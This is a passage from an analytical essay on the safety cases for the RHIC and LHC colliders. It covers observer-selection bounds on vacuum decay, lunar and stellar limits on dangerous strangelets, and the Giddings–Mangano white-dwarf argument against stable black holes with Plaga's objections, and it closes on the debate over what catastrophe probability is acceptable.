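The claim that destruction would be visible fails for vacuum decay. A bubble expanding at the speed of light would arrive together with the first light from it, so nobody could see it before being destroyed. Even if such bubbles were common, the only observers would be in places the bubbles had not yet reached, and they would see an intact sky. Because of this observer selection effect, our survival is little evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noted that the Earth's survival does not even seem to rule out vacuum decay sterilising a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, since we might just have been very lucky.

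For strangelets and black holes, they removed the bias by using objects whose destruction would not have killed us. If Mars had turned into strange matter a billion years ago, astronomers would still detect its mass from its pull on other planets, but they would not see a normal planet there. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has been destroyed this way in 4.6 billion years. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light as they pass in front of it, which shows that they have not collapsed either. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence would be biased only if the destruction of one body tended to spread to others, including Earth.

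For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were frequent, few regions would stay intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Let $f(t)$ be the rate at which habitable planets form at time $t$, and $\tau$ the average time before a catastrophe reaches a given place. The formation times that observers find for their own planets then follow

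$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Tegmark and Bostrom took $f(t)$ from simulations of planet formation and calculated what fraction of observers would live on a planet as young as ours or younger. If $\tau$ were 1.1 billion years, only one observer in a thousand would. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once every billion years.

Someone who ignored observer selection would have inferred a rate below roughly one per 14 billion years, the age of the universe, so the correction weakens the argument by a factor of about ten. That loss is negligible because at least $10^{25}$ times as many heavy-ion collisions have occurred in the universe as RHIC was going to produce.

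Kent objected to the method in a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, and a strangelet that drifted past before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby. For hazards like these, a planet's chance of surviving since its formation is the same whether it formed early or late, so the date can't be used to estimate how common they are. Kent is right about these hazards, but the objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date. A bubble that swept through this region before the Earth existed would have prevented the Earth from forming.

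Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Tegmark and Bostrom understood Busza and colleagues to have shown that natural events would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so they divided their rate by 1,000 to get a limit of $10^{-12}$ a year on the risk from accelerators. Kent replied that on sufficiently conservative assumptions the Brookhaven figures support a factor of only ten. The dispute matters for strangelets but not for vacuum decay, where the true factor is enormously larger than either number.

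### Strangelets, the Moon and the stars

A cosmic ray that hits something at rest sends the debris forward at great speed. In a collider, the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so some of the products may be almost stationary. Dar and colleagues calculated that a strangelet made at the centre of a RHIC-like cosmic-ray collision would leave at about 99.995% of the speed of light. It would hit other nuclei and almost certainly break up before it stopped. An identical strangelet made at RHIC might come to rest intact in the surrounding equipment.

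The difference in speed has a huge effect. Busza and colleagues estimated the chance that a strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons (protons or neutrons) and one unit of negative charge would survive being slowed down in lunar soil:

$$P = e^{-350(\gamma-1)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

This gives about 17% at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.07% at a fifth, and a few chances in $10^{24}$ at half.

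The argument uses the Moon because cosmic rays reaching the Earth mostly strike light nuclei in the atmosphere, such as nitrogen. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in the soil about $10^{28}$ times at the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS. At RHIC's energy, the number is about $2\times10^{22}$. If the incoming nucleus must also be as heavy as gold, the number falls to $2\times10^{17}$. If the target must be gold too, the Moon provides no useful limit.

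The Moon's survival is therefore reassuring only if iron is a fair substitute for gold and some of the strangelets come out slowly enough to survive. Busza and his colleagues thought both assumptions were reasonable. Strangelets need a high density of nucleons to form, and that density is greatest among the fragments of the original nuclei, some of which move slowly relative to the soil. Dar and colleagues deliberately assumed that every strangelet forms at the centre of the collision, in which case none would be slow enough to survive and the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Moon argument could fail without this assumption about speed, if gold collisions produced strangelets much more readily than collisions involving iron.

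Results from RHIC later supported both assumptions, although only by analogy, because none of the particles it measured was a strangelet. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are nearly the same size as iron, and the model that described gold collisions also fitted the copper collisions. According to Ellis and colleagues, every kind of particle that RHIC measured had at least as broad a spread of velocities as Busza and colleagues had assumed for strangelets.

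Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions between two heavy cosmic rays in space. Some of these pairs meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies, as the beams do in a collider, and their products can be slow. A slow strangelet would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars within about five million years, and a newly forming star would later sweep it up. If the strangelet then converted the star into strange matter, the conversion would release about 100 times the light and kinetic energy of a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, so strangelet production must be rare. Dar and colleagues used this argument to obtain their limit of one slow strangelet in $10^{19}$ collisions, counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold at RHIC's energy or above.

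This argument requires the strangelet to last for millions of years. One that lasted only a thousandth of a second, for example, would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing. Kent suggested two other ways the argument could fail. A strangelet might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, which is nearly all it would meet between the stars, but keep growing if it absorbed the heavier nuclei found on Earth. It might also recoil from the decay that follows each absorption, until it was moving fast enough to break up.

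Lunar and stellar evidence have different gaps. The stellar evidence doesn't cover a short-lived strangelet, but the lunar evidence does, because on the Moon the strangelet would have as much time to react as at RHIC. A strangelet that forms only at the centre of a collision, or only from gold, is covered by the stellar evidence but not the lunar. A dangerous strangelet would need an awkward combination of properties to escape both. Busza and colleagues called such scenarios contrived, but admitted that on worst-case assumptions observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit. The argument is weaker for the LHC, because suitable cosmic rays are rarer at its higher energy. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller there.

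Magnetic monopoles are an easier case, because their magnetic charge is so strong that the Earth would stop them at any speed. Speed is a problem again for black holes, because a fast neutral one could pass straight through the Earth. Physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop it.

### Ice in a furnace

Busza and colleagues relied more on physical reasons for thinking that a dangerous strangelet could not arise than on the cosmic-ray limits, which they never regarded as central to their case. A dangerous strangelet could arise only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted, their preferred charge were negative, and a collision could make such a lump.

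Bulk stability is the hardest of these to rule out. Edward Witten suggested in 1984 that strange matter might have less energy than ordinary nuclei. The existence of ordinary nuclei doesn't refute this, because a nucleus could not easily turn into strange matter. Many of its quarks would have to change into strange quarks at the same time. The theory of quarks is well established but too difficult to solve for this case, so physicists use simplified models. Most of these make stability look unlikely but don't exclude it.

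Small strangelets are less stable than large ones because a greater share of their quarks lie near the surface. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that surface effects add about 50 MeV per nucleon to the energy of a strangelet the size of 20 nucleons, and 85 MeV per nucleon at 10 nucleons. The binding energy of an ordinary nucleus is only about 8 MeV per nucleon, so surface effects this large could easily make a small strangelet fall apart.

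A strangelet, a lump of up, down and strange quarks, would have no net charge if it contained equal numbers of each. Strange quarks are heavier and take more energy to make, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves the strangelet positively charged. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but would also tend to push the strangelet apart. A negatively charged strangelet is also harder to produce because it needs more strange quarks. One with 20 nucleons' worth of quarks contains 12 strange quarks if its charge is +4 and 22 if its charge is −1.

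Busza and his colleagues put most weight on the difficulty of production. A strangelet, like a nucleus, would be held together by at most tens of MeV per nucleon, and the debris of a heavy-ion collision is at well over 100 MeV, or more than a trillion degrees. They compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. In the thermal model, which treats the particles as coming from a hot gas in equilibrium, each extra nucleon makes a nucleus rarer by a factor of

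$$e^{-(m-\mu)/T},$$

where $m$ is the nucleon's mass (939 MeV), $T$ is the temperature and $\mu$ measures the surplus of matter over antimatter. At the LHC, $T$ was expected to be about 165 MeV and $\mu$ very small, so the factor is about 1/300. For a nucleus of ten nucleons, Ellis and colleagues calculated a total suppression of $3\times10^{-25}$. They put the chance of making even one such nucleus in this way, over the whole LHC programme, at about $10^{-13}$. These figures are for ordinary nuclei, and a strangelet of the same size should be rarer still.

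On this account, raising the collision energy reduces the danger, because the surplus of matter spreads over a larger volume, $\mu$ falls, and large lumps become rarer. For light nuclei, the measured factor per extra nucleon was 1/50 at the AGS and about 1/300 at a more energetic accelerator at CERN. Any strangelets should have appeared more readily at the older machines, which had run without incident.

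The relative numbers of different particles measured at RHIC after 2000 fitted the thermal model well, including those of the rare omega particles, which contain three strange quarks. The data also counted against distillation, the one proposed mechanism that might have made strangelets more likely at higher energies. In that process, a hot lump of quarks would cool slowly by giving off particles that carry away strange antiquarks, leaving strange quarks to accumulate. But the debris at RHIC flew apart within about $10^{-23}$ seconds, far too quickly for this. The STAR experiment searched directly for strangelets and found none, which limited the production of any that last longer than a tenth of a nanosecond to less than one per million head-on gold collisions. RHIC was going to make hundreds of billions of collisions, so that limit is weak on its own, and the support for the thermal model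 matters more.

Ellis and colleagues proposed repeating the check as soon as the LHC began colliding heavy nuclei, since a thousand collisions would be enough for a first test. CERN reported in 2011 that the early data had confirmed the main ingredients of their estimate. The thermal model could still fail for strangelets, which may not exist and whose rate of formation no experiment has measured. But a new mechanism would have to produce strangelets many orders of magnitude more often than the model predicts, without detectably affecting the particles that physicists can count.

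### Hazards the argument cannot reach

Cosmic rays provide evidence only about events they have caused many times, and only if the damage would be visible. Dar and colleagues described a strangelet whose damage to stars would not be. If strange matter were stable only up to the mass of the Earth, stars could contain Earth-sized strange cores without looking unusual, while a strangelet on Earth would consume the planet. They dismissed the idea because the relevant constants would have to match a particular value to about one part in $10^{49}$.

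Other hazards have no natural counterpart, so the Moon's survival is not evidence against them. Some people worried that the LHC's beam might set off fusion in the carbon block that absorbs it, or an explosion in the liquid helium that cools the magnets. CERN addressed each mechanism separately. Sustained fusion needs something to compress the fuel, and a beam arriving from one side does not compress the carbon. Helium is extremely stable, and earlier accelerators had used it in liquid form without mishap. The physicists at Los Alamos also had to analyze the mechanism directly, because nothing in the Earth's history was known to have heated air as a nuclear bomb would.

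Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that their limit covers natural catastrophes, and covers accelerator disasters only if equivalent events happen more often in nature. They excluded dangers that arise only once someone has developed a particular technology, such as nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology.

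## The argument that collider black holes are harmless

The reviewers of RHIC dealt with black holes in about a page. To see how close a collision would come to making one, Busza and colleagues calculated the ratio

$$k = \frac{2GM}{Rc^2},$$

where $M$ is the mass equivalent of the collision energy, $R$ is the size of the region that holds it and $G$ is Newton's constant of gravity. A black hole forms when $k$ reaches 1, because light can then no longer escape. They assumed that all the energy gathered in a region about a hundredth the size of a proton, and reported $k = 10^{-22}$. The numbers they put in actually give about $3\times10^{-33}$, so they overstated the danger more than ten billion times. The slip is harmless because it errs towards caution. A second ratio, for the quantum effects of gravity, came to $10^{-34}$ and grows with the square of the energy. They called the prospect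 of an accelerator bringing it anywhere near 1 in the foreseeable future a "pipe dream".

Both ratios assume that Newton's constant has the same value inside a proton as in a laboratory, and nobody had checked. Even in 2007, experiments had tested gravity only down to about 44 micrometres, roughly half the width of a hair. In 1998, a year before the RHIC review, Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali had proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, into which gravity spreads but the other forces do not. With $n$ extra dimensions of size $R_n$, the gravitational force at a distance $r$ would follow

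$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{2+n}} \quad (r \ll R_n), \qquad F \propto \frac{1}{r^{2}} \quad (r \gg R_n).$$

Gravity would then strengthen so quickly at short distances that colliding particles might form black holes at energies of a few TeV, instead of the $10^{16}$ TeV that ordinary gravity requires.

In *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* (2001), the theorists Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas worked out what this meant for the LHC, then under construction. Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg did the same that year. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, who became the most persistent technical critic of CERN's case, cites a prediction that the LHC could produce up to about one black hole per second.

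In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson calls the 1999 assurance substantially mistaken. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he makes a similar point about Wilczek's letter to *Scientific American*. He is right about the forecast for future machines, which held for only two years and overlooked an idea already in print. But the conclusion about RHIC still holds, because pairs of particles collide there with only 0.2 TeV, and experiments have since shown that gravity cannot become strong below about 1 TeV.

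### Hawking radiation and the doubts about it

The LHC Safety Study Group's answer, in its 2003 report, was that any black holes would evaporate. Hawking had calculated that a black hole gives off particles as a hot object gives off light, with a temperature that rises as the hole shrinks:

$$k_B T = \frac{(n+1)\,\hbar c}{4\pi R}.$$

Here $R$ is the hole's radius and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. A hole made at the LHC would have a radius of around $2\times10^{-19}$ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton, and a temperature above a thousand trillion degrees. It would last about $10^{-27}$ seconds. Light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton in that time, so the hole would not have time to absorb anything.

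But some specialists doubted the derivation. Traced back in time towards the edge of the hole, an escaping particle's wave has a wavelength that shrinks without limit. Hawking's calculation therefore applied known physics at energies where that physics almost certainly fails. Adam Helfer concluded in a 2003 review, "Do black holes radiate?", that without a theory of quantum gravity there would be no compelling theoretical case for or against the radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, one of the founders of the subject, and Ralf Schützhold described general conditions under which the radiation appears. They also found counterexamples that did not seem artificial to them, and called the question open for real black holes.

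These doubts were more about the proof than the effect. Other physicists had derived the same radiation by methods that avoid the extreme energies. Work on fluids also supported the effect. Sound waves cannot escape upstream in a fluid that flows faster than sound, and the equations for these waves predict a close counterpart of Hawking radiation, even though a fluid, being made of atoms, has no arbitrarily short waves. By 2007 Unruh was calling Hawking's derivation "nonsense" and the effect "almost certainly right". Someone who agreed with him on both points could reasonably expect the holes to evaporate and still want a safety case that did not depend on evaporation.

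### What would happen if the holes did not evaporate

Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a theorist at CERN, made the most thorough attempt to supply one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They conceded that Hawking's original derivation used apparently invalid assumptions, then considered what would follow if his conclusion were wrong too. The 2008 review took most of its case on black holes from their paper.

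The first reason to expect decay doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, any decay happens eventually unless a conservation law forbids it. Ordinary particles can carry away every conserved property of a hole made from two quarks or gluons (the particles that bind quarks), so the hole can decay back into them. Ellis and colleagues added that the rates of production and decay are linked, so a hole that forms readily should also decay quickly. The quantum mechanical principle is a very secure reason to expect decay, but a less secure guide to its speed. Giddings and Mangano inferred a lifetime near $10^{-27}$ seconds because they saw nothing in the problem that would make it longer.

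If the holes were stable, most of them would still carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A charged object passing through matter loses energy at a well-measured rate, whatever is inside it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a hole with one unit of charge and a mass below about 7 TeV, even at the speed a cosmic-ray collision would give it. The Sun would stop holes with masses well above 100 TeV. By now both bodies would contain billions of these holes, yet neither shows any visible effect.

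A hole could lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a very strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles and the hole absorbs the one with the opposite charge to its own. This mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so it would be odd for one to work without the other, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They did not rule it out, because Schwinger pairs form outside the hole's edge, while Hawking radiation involves the edge itself. They therefore went on to consider holes that were both stable and neutral.

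### How fast a neutral hole would grow

Most neutral holes made at the LHC would fly off into space, because they would be moving faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. A few might be slow enough to stay. Such a hole would gain mass at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \pi r_c^2\,\rho\, v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the surrounding matter, $v$ is its speed relative to the hole and $r_c$ is the distance within which the hole captures it. At first $r_c$ is the distance at which the hole's gravity can pull a nucleus away from the electric forces that hold it in place. Once $r_c$ exceeds the size of an atom, about one ångström (Å, a tenth of a nanometre), matter flows in from all sides like a fluid. For most of this growth $r_c$ is much larger than the hole, so the calculation needs only the well-tested behaviour of ordinary matter and no theory of the hole's interior.

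The strong, extra-dimensional form of gravity helps the hole only while $r_c$ is smaller than a crossover distance $R_C$, which is usually five or six times the size of the extra dimensions. Beyond it there is only the ordinary gravity of a very small mass, and growth becomes extremely slow. The smaller the extra dimensions, the earlier this happens. Their size depends on how many there are:

$$R_n \approx 2\times10^{-19}\ \text{m} \times \left(2.4\times10^{15}\right)^{2/n},$$

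if gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. This gives half a millimetre for two extra dimensions, 36 Å for three and only 0.1 Å for four. A single extra dimension would be far too large to have escaped notice, unless space is strongly curved along it. Theorists call such a dimension warped.

At the crossover the hole goes through two slow stages, and each takes at least

$$t \approx 3\ \text{billion years} \times \frac{200\ \text{Å}}{R_C}.$$

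With $R_C$ at 200 Å, the two together exceed the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. If the crossover is any shorter, the hole cannot do noticeable damage before the Sun dies. With four or more extra dimensions, the hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after a hundred billion years.

For larger crossover distances, Giddings and Mangano calculated growth times of tens of thousands of years with two extra dimensions and about 300,000 years in an extreme warped case. These are lower limits, because they chose assumptions that made the hole grow as fast as possible. They still considered the times "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so they needed evidence from outside the Earth for these cases.

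### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, has about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A fast neutral black hole would have to travel about three million kilometres through matter as dense as the Earth to slow down, but only a kilometre or two through the centre of a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano compared the amount of matter along a white dwarf's diameter with the amount needed to stop a hole completely. If there are two extra dimensions, a white dwarf of one solar mass has twice the matter needed to stop a 14 TeV hole, the heaviest the LHC could conceivably make. If there are three, only a white dwarf above 1.1 solar masses could stop the heaviest holes, but those holes would need more than 20 billion years to grow in the Earth anyway.

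Once caught, a hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. If the crossover distance were more than about 15 Å, the hole would consume the star within roughly five million years. The survival of older white dwarfs therefore rules out such distances. Below 200 Å, a hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The two ranges overlap by more than a factor of ten, so neither limit has to be exact.

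| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to grow in the Earth | Longest survival of an affected star |
|---|---|---|
| One, strongly warped | about 300,000 years | white dwarf: a few thousand years |
| Two | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf: a few thousand years |
| Three | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the hole's mass | white dwarf: 80 million years |
| Four to seven | about 100 billion years | neutron star: about 10 million years |

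A white dwarf can serve as evidence only if it is massive enough to stop the holes and old enough that dangerous ones would already have destroyed it. Its magnetic field must also be weak, because a strong field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they hit. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, with ages of about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, estimated from how far the stars had cooled. Another measurement suggests a lower mass for the oldest, WD2159-754, but three of the others are also at least a billion years old.

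A white dwarf would also trap more than enough black holes for the argument to hold. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which are much less effective at producing them than protons of the same energy, it would trap more than 5,000 every ten million years.

White dwarfs can't stop the heaviest holes if there are four or more extra dimensions. In those cases the holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, but Giddings and Mangano wanted a second line of evidence. They used neutron stars, which are far denser and would stop any hole within a fraction of a millimetre. The magnetic fields of these stars, at least a hundred million gauss, would keep out most suitable cosmic rays, so the calculation uses neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays heading for the neutron star hit the companion instead, and any neutral holes they make continue to the neutron star, unaffected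 by its field.

This evidence is weaker. Giddings and Mangano expected about five 14 TeV black holes per million years of full exposure if only 10% of the cosmic rays were protons, and a typical pair of stars provides about two million years of full exposure. They hoped later data would strengthen the limit by showing that the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly protons, but the mixture seems to include heavier nuclei. The white dwarf limit doesn't have this problem, because they calculated it for pure iron.

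### Arguments in layers

This is a layered argument, in which each line is meant to hold if the one before it fails. For a disaster, the LHC must make black holes ($A$), they must be stable ($B$) and neutral ($C$), they must grow quickly in the Earth ($D$), and the stars must somehow have survived them ($E$). The probability of all five is

$$P = P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)\,P(D\mid A,B,C)\,P(E\mid A,B,C,D).$$

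The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability must be judged assuming that every earlier layer has failed. If black holes turned out not to evaporate, physicists would have misunderstood something basic about them, and would have to trust their other beliefs about black holes less. Multiplying the probabilities as if the layers were independent could therefore make the product far too small.

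Here, though, some of the connections between possible errors favour safety. Whatever suppressed Hawking radiation would probably suppress the Schwinger mechanism too, so holes made by cosmic rays would stay charged and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. If holes grow faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, the Earth is in more danger, but white dwarfs should have disappeared even sooner. If holes grow more slowly, the survival of white dwarfs is weaker evidence, but the Earth is in less danger. An error in the growth rate is therefore unlikely to undermine the argument, as long as it affects the Earth and white dwarfs alike.

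To defeat the argument, a critic must describe a hypothetical black hole that would devastate the Earth but leave a white dwarf looking normal. Plaga described one in August 2008.

### Plaga's objection

Plaga started from a model published by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, which has one warped extra dimension. In this model, small black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking predicted, and the power they radiate is proportional to their mass. In Plaga's example, a hole caught in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within milliseconds. By then the pressure of its radiation holds back the surrounding matter, and from that point the hole gives off energy as fast as it takes in mass.

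The hole would stay small, but it would put out $5\times10^{16}$ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second and 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. In a white dwarf, a similar hole would add about a ten-thousandth to the star's normal output, which astronomers would not notice, and the star would survive for many times the present age of the universe. If this were right, the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the Earth is safe.

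The reply came within weeks. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, pointed out that the power of Hawking radiation depends on a hole's radius, roughly as

$$P \sim 10^{-4}\,\frac{\hbar c^2}{R^2}.$$

For the radius of $10^{-7}$ metres in Plaga's example, this is a tenth of a microwatt, $10^{23}$ times lower than his figure. They traced the difference to a formula that assumes ordinary gravity's relation between mass and radius. Under that relation, a black hole of about a kilogram would be vastly smaller than the one Plaga described.

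Plaga answered in a later version that he had followed the Casadio–Harms model, which does not use the standard formula at these masses. That is accurate, but it does not resolve the physical difficulty. His scenario needs holes that radiate less than Hawking predicted, yet it ends with one that radiates $10^{23}$ times more than Hawking would predict for its size. The model also looks unreliable where a hole passes to ordinary gravity. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, found that a hole's calculated radius can jump by 19 orders of magnitude in this transition, and took the jump as a likely sign that the theory needs a better description of it.

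Casadio and colleagues also calculated the growth directly and argued that there would be no catastrophe because the holes would evaporate before they became large. Plaga accepted the calculation but disputed one of its inputs. The result holds if a certain critical mass in the model is below about 10,000 kilograms. Casadio and colleagues had estimated this mass at 100 kilograms or less by assuming a length scale of one micrometre for the extra dimension, but experiments allowed up to 44 micrometres, which gives 110,000 kilograms by the same formula. Plaga seems to have been right on this point, because Casadio's group had introduced one micrometre as an example and then treated it more or less as a limit.

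Plaga's scenario has another problem, which he mentioned only in a footnote. At 5,000 every ten million years, a white dwarf would collect half a million holes in a billion years. By his own figures, their combined output would be some 50 times the star's normal cooling, which astronomers would certainly notice. He suggested that the holes might merge and so remain few, but he left that question for further study, even though his answer to the white dwarf evidence depends on it.

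Giddings and Mangano did not address Plaga's second, simpler objection in their reply. Their calculation of how white dwarfs stop black holes applies only to holes at least three times heavier than the energy scale at which gravity becomes strong. Nobody can predict how lighter ones behave. If they interacted more weakly than expected, the fast ones made by cosmic rays might pass through a white dwarf, while a slow one made at the LHC could remain in the Earth and have time to grow. Plaga estimated that, for two extra dimensions, an interaction less than ten times weaker would be enough.

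This is a gap in the white dwarf evidence. Evidence from neutron stars mostly fills it, because they are many kilometres across and can stop a black hole in less than a millimetre, so they would still stop one if the interaction were ten times weaker. But the neutron star limit, unlike the white dwarf limit, depends on the make-up of cosmic rays, which is uncertain.

Plaga thought that a "definite residual risk" remained but did not quantify it. He proposed that CERN raise the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, examine the results before going further, and set up its detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole immediately and stop the machine. CERN did raise the energy in stages, but for technical reasons. The LHC first ran at 7 and 8 TeV, compared with 2 TeV at the previous most powerful collider, and reached 13 TeV in 2015.

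### Replaced or reinforced?

Between 1999 and 2008, physicists kept concluding that colliders were safe, but their reasons changed. They first said that colliders could not make black holes, then that the holes would evaporate, and then that white dwarfs showed the holes to be harmless. Johnson writes that this pattern could be evidence of research aimed at a particular result. He quotes John Ellis of CERN, a co-author of the 2008 review, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate the arguments. Johnson adds that none of this makes the LHC dangerous.

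His description fits the first change better than the second. The claim that no foreseeable collider could make black holes did fail and had to be replaced, but nobody showed that black holes do not evaporate. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004, but Ellis and colleagues kept this 2003 argument as their first reason in 2008 and added the astronomical evidence as a check in case it was wrong.

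It also matters whether the 2008 work could have produced unfavorable results, and in places it did. Giddings and Mangano reported that neither the Earth nor the Sun reliably stops neutral black holes, so the simple appeal to cosmic rays fails for them. They also reported that such black holes might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years if there are two extra dimensions. If white dwarfs had been ten times less dense, or if all the known ones had strong magnetic fields, the argument would have had an obvious gap.

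So criticism strengthened the case, but this doesn't fully answer Johnson. For five years, while CERN was building the machine, its published case that black holes would be harmless depended on an effect that nobody had observed and whose derivation experts were disputing. Physicists confident of the answer had little reason to look for weak points. The assurances of 1999 and 2003 sounded as firm as the one of 2008, so a reader could not tell from their tone which was best supported.

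### Results from the LHC, and larger colliders

The LHC's experiments have looked for black holes since 2010 and found none. An evaporating hole would produce a burst of energetic particles in all directions. In 2018 the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the two largest detectors, excluded such holes up to masses of about 10 TeV in some models. This result does not directly constrain holes that don't evaporate, because they would not produce the burst.

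Searches for missing energy are more useful for safety. If extra dimensions exist, some collisions should send gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, into them, and the energy they carry would seem to disappear. In 2021 the ATLAS collaboration, which runs the other large detector, reported no sign of this. Its data imply that gravity cannot become strong below 11.2 TeV if there are two extra dimensions, or below 5.9 TeV if there are six. Giddings and Mangano took three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong as a cautious threshold for making a black hole. Even with six extra dimensions, that threshold is at least 17.7 TeV, above the LHC's maximum of 14 TeV. By their criterion, the LHC cannot make black holes in these models, which include the case that had worried them most, two extra dimensions. Warped dimensions need separate limits, and so do the lighter objects in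 Plaga's second objection.

A more powerful collider would need a new analysis. Physicists have proposed machines of around 100 TeV. A cosmic-ray proton needs about $5\times10^{18}$ eV to match the collision energy of such a machine, 50 times more than for the LHC. Protons with that much energy are roughly 2,500 times rarer, and a white dwarf's magnetic field affects them more. Anton Sokolov and Maxim Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a 100 TeV collider in "Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider" (2017). They concluded that the collider could not produce stable charged black holes, but did not claim the same for neutral ones.

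## What probability of catastrophe would be low enough

The physicists who studied strangelets at RHIC in 1999 put numbers on the risk, unlike those who studied black holes at the LHC. Their numbers started an argument about how small a chance of destroying the Earth has to be to be acceptable. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson explained the appeal of a number in a *Nature* commentary that year, which Kent quotes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. They wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster".

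### The bounds for a ten-year run

RHIC was due to make about $2\times10^{11}$ gold collisions over ten years. Dar and colleagues used observations of stars to set a limit of one dangerous strangelet in $10^{19}$ collisions, which means the probability of catastrophe over the whole run is at most $2\times10^{-8}$, or one in 50 million. They also considered a strangelet that takes far longer to consume a star. Astronomers would be less likely to notice because the star would release its energy more slowly, so the bound rises a hundredfold to $2\times10^{-6}$.

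Busza and colleagues did a similar sum for the Moon in the revised version of their paper. They started from the $10^{28}$ lunar collisions between iron nuclei at the energy of the older AGS accelerator, and assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of $10^{22}$ RHIC collisions. Since the Moon is still there, they took the chance of a dangerous strangelet to be below $10^{-22}$ per collision, and

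$$2\times10^{11} \times 10^{-22} = 2\times10^{-11}.$$

The result depends heavily on which natural collisions one accepts as substitutes for RHIC's.

| Evidence | Natural collisions that count | Bound for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | iron on iron, AGS energy | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| Moon | gold on iron, AGS energy | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Moon | iron on iron, RHIC energy | $10^{-5}$ |
| Moon | gold on iron, RHIC energy | none |
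| Stars (Dar and colleagues) | gold on gold, RHIC energy | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Stars (Busza and colleagues) | iron on iron, AGS energy | $10^{-21}$ |

Excluding the row with no bound, the figures for a single machine span 16 orders of magnitude. Busza and colleagues trusted both the lower energy and iron as substitutes, and they took the first row very seriously.

The first version of "Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" gave lunar bounds ten times weaker than those in the later version. The weakest was about one in 10,000, which the paper said left "a comfortable margin of error". It also called the bound from Dar and colleagues "a factor of $10^8$ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". But multiplying that bound by $10^8$ gives an expected two dangerous strangelets during the run, and so an 86% chance of destroying the Earth.

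Dar and colleagues' statement that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years has the same flaw. If the risk were as high as their bound allows, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, with a 63% chance of making at least one. They had shown only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in such a run.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions. The revised paper states that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and it bases the case for safety mainly on theory. Kent accepted this as an adequate scientific correction but was unhappy with how Brookhaven handled it. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to have them reauthorised. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers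 to the uncorrected paper.

### How the Moon's survival misled

Oddly, four distinguished physicists were comfortable with a one-in-10,000 bound on the risk of the world ending. Kent guessed at the reason in a note he added to his paper in 2015.

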